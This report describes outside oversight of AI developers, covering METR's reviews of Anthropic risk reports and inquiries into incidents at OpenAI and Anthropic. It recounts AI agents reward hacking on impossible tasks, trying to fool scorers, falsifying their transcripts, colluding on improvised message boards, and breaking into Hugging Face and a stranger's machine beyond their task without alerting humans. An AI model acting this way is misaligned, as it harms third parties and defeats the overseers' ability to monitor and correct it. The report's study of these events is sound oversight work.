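One reason for this caution was that Anthropic's alignment tests might not have been sensitive enough. METR expected the model to recognise many of the artificial scenarios, as it had in AISI's testing. METR also knew of bad behaviour that Anthropic's assessment had not caught. While measuring time horizons, it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, although it had not used identical methods to detect cheating in the two models. METR marked itself "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment.

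Private information did not always help Anthropic's case. The company had tested whether Opus 4.6 could secretly complete a suspicious side task. It told METR that these experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model's ability, but slightly more inclined to expect uncaught errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

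After reading METR's draft, Anthropic revised the report, and METR dropped two significant and six minor issues. One was that Anthropic had focused on dangerous goals arising from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour, when such goals could also arise in other stages of training. METR (2026) published its reviews of both versions, so readers can see which criticisms the revision resolved.

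### The survey of 16 employees

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automated research and development. A model that could do research by itself might advance AI or weapons faster than people could manage the dangers. Anthropic said that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research and was not very close to doing so. It also said that AI research was the field the company understood best and could serve as an early proxy for other fields. It therefore concluded that the risk from automated research in any field was very low.

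The evidence for the first step was thin. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had saturated, meaning models scored too high for the tests to rule out dangerous ability. Anthropic instead relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and the software around it.

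Eleven of the 16 participants said this was unlikely. Three said it was likely and two thought it was already possible, according to figures from Anthropic's system card that METR cited in March. Anthropic then contacted the five who had said it was likely or already possible, and reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

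For this review, METR saw the survey questions, summaries of the follow-up conversations, an internal review of the report, and some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs that AI was accelerating the company's research. METR published two versions of its findings in May 2026. The original assessed the report as received, and the updated version assumed Anthropic would make certain corrections. The table lists the objections in both.

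| Objection | METR's rating | In the updated review? |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest answer available was "<50% chance" | Significant | Yes |
| Staff may misjudge how AI affects their work | Significant | Yes |
| Anthropic did not rule out a large acceleration short of full automation | Significant | Yes |
| Anthropic gave no explicit argument that AI research is an early proxy for other fields | Significant | Yes |
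| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no" | Significant | No |
| The survey had only 16 responses | Minor | Yes |
| The title and wording may have encouraged low-risk answers | Minor | Yes |
| Anthropic followed up only with staff whose answers implied higher risk | Minor | Yes |
| The report left out the word "modest" when describing the improvements | Minor | No |

The survey's most damaging problem is probably that its answer options were too broad. An employee who saw a 40% chance that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months would have chosen the same answer, "less than 50%", as one who saw a chance of one in a thousand, so the survey could not distinguish an alarming chance from a negligible one. Asking more people would not have helped, because even a unanimous "less than 50%" from the whole company would have been just as ambiguous. METR suggested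 adding an option for "<1% chance" or letting people write in any percentage.

The small sample also adds uncertainty. Even if all 16 had said no at the outset, and Anthropic had picked them at random, up to about 17% of its staff could still have disagreed (at 95% confidence). METR was more concerned about whether the staff were right. Its randomised trials of AI's effect on software developers' productivity had left it sceptical that people judge such effects accurately. It especially doubted that employees could estimate the most that better software might get out of a model they had spent little time with.

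METR also thought the wording might have pushed people towards reassuring answers. The survey was called "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after a higher tier of safeguards in Anthropic's policy, and employees read at the start that it was a main input on whether that tier applied. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Employees could therefore tell which answers would have consequences for the company and what their colleagues expected.

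The follow-up conversations could bias the result in the same direction. Someone who has misunderstood a question can err either way, but Anthropic rechecked only the answers that implied higher risk. If it had also questioned the other eleven, some of them might have become less confident that the model fell short. METR found no reason to think Anthropic had strongly pressured the five, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. It rated this problem and the wording as minor, which may be generous given that nearly a third of the participants had changed or clarified their answers.

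One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR restated the result more accurately, saying that 15 participants saw a less than 50% chance and one had not directly answered. This information appeared only in private correspondence, so a reader of Anthropic's public documents could not have found the error.

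METR published an original review and an updated one, which left out two objections because METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement about the missing answer and add the word "modest". The updated review had no remaining complaint about how clearly Anthropic presented its evidence. Anthropic had not yet made the changes when METR published both reviews, and METR advised readers to use the original. The corrections would make the description of the survey more accurate but would not make the survey better evidence. Both reviews found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

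The argument also had problems that a better survey would not have fixed. A model might take over all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the research direction. By Anthropic's standard, that would not be full automation, but METR argued that it could still massively speed up AI progress and bring the same dangers. METR thought AI research was likely to be a sound early proxy for other fields, but wanted Anthropic to support this with evidence, such as comparisons between models and human experts in each field.

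### Rejecting the argument and accepting the conclusion

Despite all this, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It would likely have disagreed based on the evidence in the original report alone. But it had its own evaluations of Opus 4.6, and the public had been using the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a field of research. Anthropic's private material, including examples of the model's mistakes, also suggested lower risk, although METR said it still needed the outside evidence to reach its conclusion.

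Showing that an argument's premises don't justify its conclusion doesn't show that the conclusion is false. METR would have needed separate evidence of danger to show that Anthropic's conclusion was false, and the separate evidence it had supported that conclusion. A headline saying that METR confirmed Anthropic's risk assessment would therefore be about as misleading as one saying that METR refuted it.

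The argument's failure still matters, because the months of public use that now support its conclusion came after Anthropic had to decide whether to release Opus 4.6. If Anthropic used the same kind of survey to clear a more capable model, it could easily get the same reassuring result even when the model was dangerous.

METR's severity ratings can hide this problem. METR rated no issue "critical", but it said that without outside evidence it would have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have rated some issues critical if Anthropic had not provided enough. The ratings therefore partly reflect what METR knew from elsewhere, and someone who only counted the critical issues would think the report's own case was stronger than METR did.

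### Two reviews of the August 2026 report

According to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's next risk report was 186 pages long, and the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) made its argument in numbered claims, including that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment was low, and that severe misalignment running through a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic also acknowledged that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed, which had been one of METR's main concerns in March.

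METR published its review of this argument on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe the review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. In his newsletter post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz summarized what appears to be the same review as questioning the report's methodology while affirming that the risk is low. Reviewers who see only the report can find gaps in its reasoning, but they are much less likely to find factual errors like the one about training pressure, which emerged only because METR had asked Anthropic for details.

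Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions while the company was reviewing their work. Anthropic had held a similar veto over METR's reviews in March and May, but had let METR say publicly that the work was under way. That made the veto less worrying, because outsiders would have noticed if either review had never appeared.

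The review published on 5 November covered automated research, a risk Anthropic had again rated "low". By then, the company's claim covered acceleration as well as full automation. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its internal research, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

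METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) used a private version of the report and much other non-public data. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said the data for METR's wider investigation included unreleased models' benchmark scores and interviews with researchers. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both can be true because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low. METR and Anthropic disagree about whether the company should already have treated the warning as triggered.

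METR published a companion study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities were advancing at about twice their rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The wide range supports the review's more cautious word, "plausible". The study describes the company in October, so it can't by itself show what was true of the July models.

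Outsiders have little chance of checking the estimate. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said revealing what was driving the speedup could help other companies go faster.

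The terms of the November review let METR disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. But readers still have to take more on trust than they did in May, when METR could quote the survey question and explain what was wrong with it. The better access probably gave METR a more accurate picture of Anthropic, but much of what it learned was information the company didn't want to publish.

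### Scoring companies from their documents

Researchers who work from published documents don't need a company's invitation and can apply the same criteria to many companies. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most of the team worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management.

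The criteria cover four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the company's decisions. They include whether the company defines the maximum risk it will accept in each domain and whether it has a dedicated executive risk officer. Stelling and colleagues score each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard), giving vague wording such as "we may consider" a lower score than a firm commitment. They weight the criteria by importance within each area, then weight the four areas equally in the total. Anthropic's scores of 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% therefore average 34%.

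That was the highest total, just ahead of OpenAI's 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The low totals partly reflect a demanding standard. But Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company matching the best framework on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could probably improve a great deal by copying commitments their competitors have already made.

Small differences between companies mean little. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, but without governance, both average about 23% across the published area scores. The scoring also involves judgement, and SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi that finished third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this connection and publish their reasons for all 780 individual scores, so a reader who suspects favouritism can check them.

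The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is broader. Stelling and colleagues count 33 indicators in six domains, covering many safety practices outside a framework. The index relies partly on the companies' own survey answers. It rates Google DeepMind above Meta, the reverse of SaferAI's order. Both rankings could be right, because Meta could make more explicit commitments in its framework while Google DeepMind does better on a wider set of measures.

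A company with a good safety document may still have poor safety practices, partly because it can break its promises. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. A company can also keep a promise that does little good. It might set a danger threshold too high to catch a dangerous model in time, or hire an outside auditor without enough expertise, and still get credit for having a threshold or an auditor. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect such weaknesses, and that it may underrate a company that does careful work but publishes little about it.

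Anthropic came first in this scoring. A few months later, METR found that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion. The two findings are compatible because the SaferAI team scored what Anthropic had promised to do about risk, while METR examined an assessment the company had carried out. The scores also apply to a May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

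## Investigating incidents and risks inside companies

METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026. The same day, agents in one of OpenAI's internal tests gained administrator control of a server that supplied software to the company's research systems. Two weeks later, agents in another round of that test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that only OpenAI staff could use drove most of the attack. OpenAI never intended to release that model, so no pre-release evaluation would have covered it.

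AI models can be dangerous before public deployment, as METR was already arguing in January 2025. Before outsiders see a model, its developer trains it by letting it attempt tasks with software tools, tests it with safeguards switched off, and often gives it to staff. It can cause harm at any of these stages. A tester who runs one agent at a time will also miss behaviour that arises only when thousands of agents share a system. To learn about such risks, outsiders have to examine the company as well as the model, either on a schedule or after something has gone wrong.

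### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR first tried a scheduled assessment, a pilot published in May as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. They also shared non-public information about the models' capabilities, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast capabilities were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved which non-public facts could appear, METR wrote one public report. The companies saw a draft of it a week before publication but had no right to approve it, whereas OpenAI had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol.

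METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that internal agents in February and March could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against efforts to stop them.

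The terms gave the companies a good deal of protection. Any company could have withdrawn silently before it approved the use of its non-public information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and left. METR also says it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its conclusion. These concessions may have been necessary to get four competitors to take part, but they make the report more useful for judging the industry than for identifying the company with the weakest oversight.

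The assessment covered the month ending 16 March. OpenAI later traced the first message its agents left for each other to 12 May, a week before METR published the assessment. METR had expected the risk to grow substantially within months and tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026, but assessing once or twice a year can easily miss changes that happen that quickly.

### How agents came to attack Hugging Face

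OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. In each task, an agent must retrieve a piece of hidden data, called a flag, to prove it broke into its target. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in an isolated environment and without the usual cyber classifiers. The agents could all reach an internal store of software packages, and some that were stuck on impossible tasks discovered they could leave messages for each other there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

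Within hours of setting up this message board, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected an automated scorer to check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way, so they spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer. As the outside investigators understand it, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags.

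The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that search. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and the next day agents ran their own commands on the company's servers. About 700 agents took part. Early on 12 July many of them stopped running, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without naming OpenAI's agents as the cause. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July, after an alert about agents attacking its own systems, and announced the link the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

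### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agreement limited them to seven questions: which models took part, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and whether the design of ExploitGym contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question and set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. Almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, and the company's own investigation and planned fixes.

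The investigators expected to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, because the first data they received was incomplete. By the end of the first visit they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the second visit, they picked 100 messages at random from the board, 15 of which concerned the attack. They could match only three of those 15 to an author in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

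OpenAI then invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple text search for agents that had used the board. When they repeated the check, they identified the likely author of 99 out of 100 messages. One miss in a sample of 100 is compatible with a true miss rate of nearly 5%, and many transcripts were missing short stretches, so the investigators estimated that they had covered a bit over 90% of the activity on the board.

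The extra data changed the findings. The investigators did not learn until the third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. If they had stopped after the planned two days, they would have published a much more reassuring account of concealment, based on a set of transcripts that left out most of the attack.

### Two accounts of the same attack

OpenAI published its own account on 26 August, the same day as the outside report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives their lengths as 37 and 91 pages. OpenAI used the outsiders' work for its report and commented on their drafts. The outsiders did not see OpenAI's text before publication and had not agreed to check it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) agrees with theirs on the main sequence of events. The table below shows where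 the two differ.

| Point | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face credentials found on 10 July | 14 | Two |
| Impossible tasks in ExploitGym | No model had ever solved 198 of 898 tasks (22%) | About 30–40%, according to the test's designers |
| Agents' main motive | Finding solutions to their tasks | Learning how the scorer worked |
| Tampering with records | No observed attempt affected the logs that graders or monitors see | At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained falsified tool calls |
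| Origins of the behaviour in training | Examined at length | Outside the agreed scope |

The first two differences matter little. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board came from the set no model had solved. This supports the outsiders' view that agents looked for ways to cheat because they were given impossible tasks.

The more important disagreement is about motive. OpenAI describes the attack as reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing the task as intended, and says the agents were looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and found that 97 had expressed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding a solution or the records of earlier attempts. Understanding the scorer was the primary motive for about 60% of the agents, and finding solutions or records was the primary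 motive for about 30%.

These motives overlapped, and the investigators had AI agents do the sorting, which they had no time to check carefully. The evidence that the scorer mattered to most agents is therefore stronger than the evidence that it mattered more than the answers. Still, the distinction affects what OpenAI should fix. Hiding the answers better might stop an agent that is only looking for a solution. An agent studying the scorer is trying to defeat the developer's means of judging its work, and it would still have that incentive if the answers were better hidden.

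The two statements about tampering are hard to reconcile. In one transcript that OpenAI gave the investigators, an agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". OpenAI's statement could be true if its graders and monitors read different records, or if OpenAI meant only that no agent had gone back and erased earlier entries (the investigators found no such erasures either). But someone who read only OpenAI's report would probably conclude that the transcripts were intact. The falsified entries that the investigators found were all small, obvious tests, though the investigators could not rule out subtler ones.

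The outside report also gives much more detail on how the agents treated one another and the people overseeing them. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined in. Many acknowledged in their chains of thought that the attack was out of scope. One explained its decision with "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering. The investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a human and none that did.

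Some agents even tried to take down the programs they were supposed to attack so that other agents could learn from the result, although this would almost certainly make their own attempts fail. This behaviour is hard to explain if each agent was simply seeking its own reward. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes the habit spread to improvised channels. That is plausible, but the outsiders were not allowed to investigate how the behaviour arose in training.

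OpenAI's report is the more damaging of the two reports about the company's own conduct, largely because of the limits OpenAI had set for the outsiders. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the software store as a message board and a route into the network, but the on-call staff advised that it did not need to stop. The store crashed on 4 July, and OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing three days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) made these missed signals its headline.

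OpenAI nevertheless calls the breach an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of events. Its own evidence casts doubt on that description. In a training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly probed systems they were not supposed to touch, and their more serious unauthorised communication rose sharply. Several OpenAI researchers also told the investigators that the models had tended to improvise message boards since at least May. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay by one of the investigators, calls the attack "a major warning shot". METR's president also discussed the attack before a US Senate subcommittee in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026).

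OpenAI also makes some reassuring claims that the outside investigators did not test. It says that the instructions and software it uses in its products can cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold, and that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The investigators thought the cyber classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but assessing this was outside their scope.

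### What the investigators could not check

Wijk and colleagues could not query the research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and said its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could read what the agents had done, but they couldn't rerun the model with clearer instructions or achievable tasks to see whether it would behave differently. They also had no direct access to data from OpenAI's infrastructure, so they had to request datasets from the company and rely on its word that the transcripts were unredacted.

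Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so the investigators delegated most of the reading to AI agents that they considered "often-unreliable". One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators checked what they could, but the agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, and some errors went unnoticed for a while.

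The agents that read the transcripts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had attacked Hugging Face. The investigators found that it often sided with the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent-sounding description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but said they might not have noticed if it had.

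This affects some findings more than others. The figure of about 1,200 agents is fairly reliable because it closely matches the number of transcripts a text search returned. The estimate of 700 attackers depends on the model's classifications. Negative findings, such as the rarity of attempts to deceive humans, are the least certain, because deception would look rare if the model missed it or classified it as acceptable. OpenAI also reported little evidence that agents tried to thwart human reviewers, but it too relied on automated review, so its agreement is weaker support than it seems.

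OpenAI also had some control over the text. It could redact any non-public information, and it allowed only 30 verbatim passages from the agents' chains of thought, down from more than 100 in the private version of the report. The investigators paraphrased some of the others. They said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted. They used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. They acknowledged that a wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in had influenced their judgement during drafting and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions.

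### METR's proposal for investigating incidents

On 28 July, the day before the agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for how such investigations should work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would first establish what happened, including which safeguards were active, how the agents reasoned, and whether they deceived people or colluded. They would also ask whether the agents would have done something worse under different circumstances. They would then look for the root cause by trying to trace the behaviour to particular training runs, and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

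The OpenAI investigation was the narrower kind. Six of its seven questions resembled ones in the proposal, but it did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents might have done worse, or how training had produced the behaviour. These questions are arguably the most important for preventing another incident. Investigators could have partly answered the first from records OpenAI already held, but they would probably have needed access to the deactivated model to answer the second.

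A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* objected to OpenAI's "extremely restrictive terms". The commenter wanted a neutral investigator with the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States. If companies refused, the commenter suggested, legislators should consider making investigations compulsory for sufficiently serious incidents. The case for this is fairly strong, because a company that fears what outsiders will find can currently decline to invite them. But Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI was forthcoming and shared more data than it had first planned, and a company might volunteer less in a compulsory investigation.

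### METR's inquiry into Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic announced a second such inquiry on 9 September 2026. After the Hugging Face breach, it had reviewed 141,006 test sessions and found three cases in which its models had attacked real organisations. It later discovered that the review had missed some sessions, which led it to a fourth case. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, Anthropic engaged METR to investigate all four cases over eight weeks, a period the two can agree to extend.

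The incidents involved Mythos 5, Opus 4.7, an internal research model and an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6. In each case, a mistake in setting up a cyber test gave the model internet access. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports that Irregular, the outside evaluator that later assessed Astra, had built all four tests. An outside inquiry into such incidents may therefore need to examine another evaluator's work as well as the developer's.

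The fourth incident, in January, began when Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own task impossible. It tried and failed to exit eight times, then found a stranger's machine on the internet and broke into it. The model gained administrator access, collected more credentials and viewed one person's private information. Anthropic found that the model considered in only 1% of its reasoning blocks whether the machine might belong to an unrelated third party. When Anthropic questioned it afterwards, the model said 79% of the time that the machine was a target built for the exercise, and the rest of the time that it was a real machine but still part of the exercise.

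Anthropic said it was less concerned about this incident than the other three, partly because the model had tried to stop first. That seems reasonable if the model was really mistaken about the target. But the model's later answers are weak evidence of what caused the attack, since a model may give a plausible explanation that doesn't match the process behind its actions. METR could test Anthropic's interpretation by looking for similar behaviour in other sessions.

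Anthropic said METR would have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and to employees with permission to share confidential information. This should allow METR to investigate whether the attacks were part of a wider pattern, a question its agreement with OpenAI had ruled out. The eight weeks from the announcement ended on 4 November, but METR's list of publications still had no report from the inquiry in late November.

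## Evaluators stationed at Anthropic and OpenAI

The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack reached their agreement with OpenAI more than two weeks after the attack ended and had to request every dataset from the company. An embedded assessment instead puts outsiders inside a developer before anything goes wrong. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluators who usually work in the developer's offices and have about the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees who assess similar risks.

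On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to hosting such evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised them "employee-like access" later that day, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Anthropic announced its programme on 15 October and OpenAI announced its own, with very different terms, on 16 November.

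### Seven design questions

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at GovAI, published their proposals in September, after the two chief executives' promises and before the first programme. They divide the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; limits on what those agents can reach; model alignment | At least all three |
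| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff and documents | All three, with the same access as comparable employees and a stated reason for any refusal |
| How long does the work last? | A fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | Continuously |
| When does it take place? | At the developer's discretion, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | Continuously, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
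| What terms govern it? | Access, security, independence and legal protection | Agreement on all four before work starts |
| What becomes public? | Nothing, a notice that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter, with narrow redactions |
| Who hears about serious concerns? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, or a government body | A named senior employee, then the board or another oversight body |

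The three areas in the first row all concern a company's use of its own models. For monitoring, evaluators would check whether the company watches all the important activity, recognises bad behaviour and reports it to a reviewer in time. For security controls, they would try to break out of the isolated environments that are supposed to contain agents. For alignment, which means that a model behaves as its developers intend, they would test checkpoints from throughout training and assess whether current techniques will still work on models three, six and twelve months from now.

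The main argument for continuous work is that these systems change quickly. A review that ends in March provides little assurance about agents that receive new tools in April. A fixed end date can also discourage evaluators from pursuing an unexpected finding. If the developer decides when reviews happen, it may invite outsiders mainly when it expects favourable results. Unannounced visits would be useful against a company that tidies up before an inspection, but they are hard to organise because they require vetting, devices and supervision to be in place first. A team in the office every day probably provides much of the same benefit.

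Under the recommended publication rules, a developer could remove sensitive information but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Evaluators would say whether any redaction mattered to their conclusions. The developer would then publish a response with a plan for carrying out the recommendations it accepted and its reasons for declining the others.

The escalation route is the weakest part of the proposal because, for now, it ends inside the company. Charnock and colleagues want the most serious unresolved concerns to reach a government body eventually, but they expect developers may be less willing to volunteer if evaluators can report them. Until then, if the board ignores an evaluator's warning, the evaluator can publish it, subject to redaction, or rely on whatever legal protection whistleblowers have.

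### Objections from developers

Developers' most obvious concern is trade secrets, since someone working in the office can overhear conversations and see systems unrelated to the review. Charnock and colleagues propose controls that other industries already use, including company laptops, activity logs, limits on taking notes off site, and a cooling-off period before an evaluator can join a competitor. They note that remote testing is also risky because the developer has to send login credentials over the internet. They argue that, with strict enough rules, an evaluator could pose less risk than an employee who is free to move directly to a rival. But a cooling-off period only restricts people who change jobs, so it doesn't cover an evaluator like METR, which works with Anthropic and OpenAI at the same time.

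A developer may also fear what evaluators will find and who else will read it. After a data breach at Capital One, a US federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report on the breach. Charnock and colleagues think developers largely have to accept this risk, since the purpose of a review is to find out whether something is wrong. As a possible concession, they discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block publication of the findings while still disclosing that the review took place. They rightly leave it out of their recommendations, since a company would be most tempted to use it when the findings were bad.

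Stationing evaluators at a company also takes staff time. For the developer, much of the work is like taking on a new employee. The burden is heavier for evaluators, because few organisations can do this work, and anyone they station at a company is unavailable for pre-release tests and research.

### METR's team at Anthropic

Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk-assessment teams, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic's staff can share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged material, and details of model architecture.

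Clubic, a French technology site, reports that Anthropic withholds details of its models' architecture from evaluators because they may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after an internal check, when the stakes justify it. The restriction could be important because Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to test whether a new architecture gives a model more control over its chain of thought, which would make the model harder to monitor. METR might need Anthropic's permission to see the information needed to answer that question.

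METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. These terms are much better than the ones METR had in March and May, when Anthropic could have vetoed its reviews. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more open during the talks.

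The six are also separated from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it may weaken a safeguard that Charnock and colleagues suggest. They worry that evaluators who spend months alongside a company's staff may lose some independence, so they propose that the evaluators' coworkers outside the company periodically review their findings. Those coworkers can't review the findings properly if they can't see the evidence.

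METR is the only organisation in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations with whatever access Anthropic chooses to give, and they need its approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly dispute. The highest tier adds employee-like access.

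Anthropic says newer partners start with less so that it can check whether they keep secrets and have the necessary skills. Anthropic decides who moves up, so an evaluator in the lowest tier needs the approval of the company it is evaluating to gain the right to publish freely. Anthropic is also working with Accenture, which it pays directly, and has begun talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

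### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI divided its programme among four organisations, each with a separate task. According to the company's announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs.

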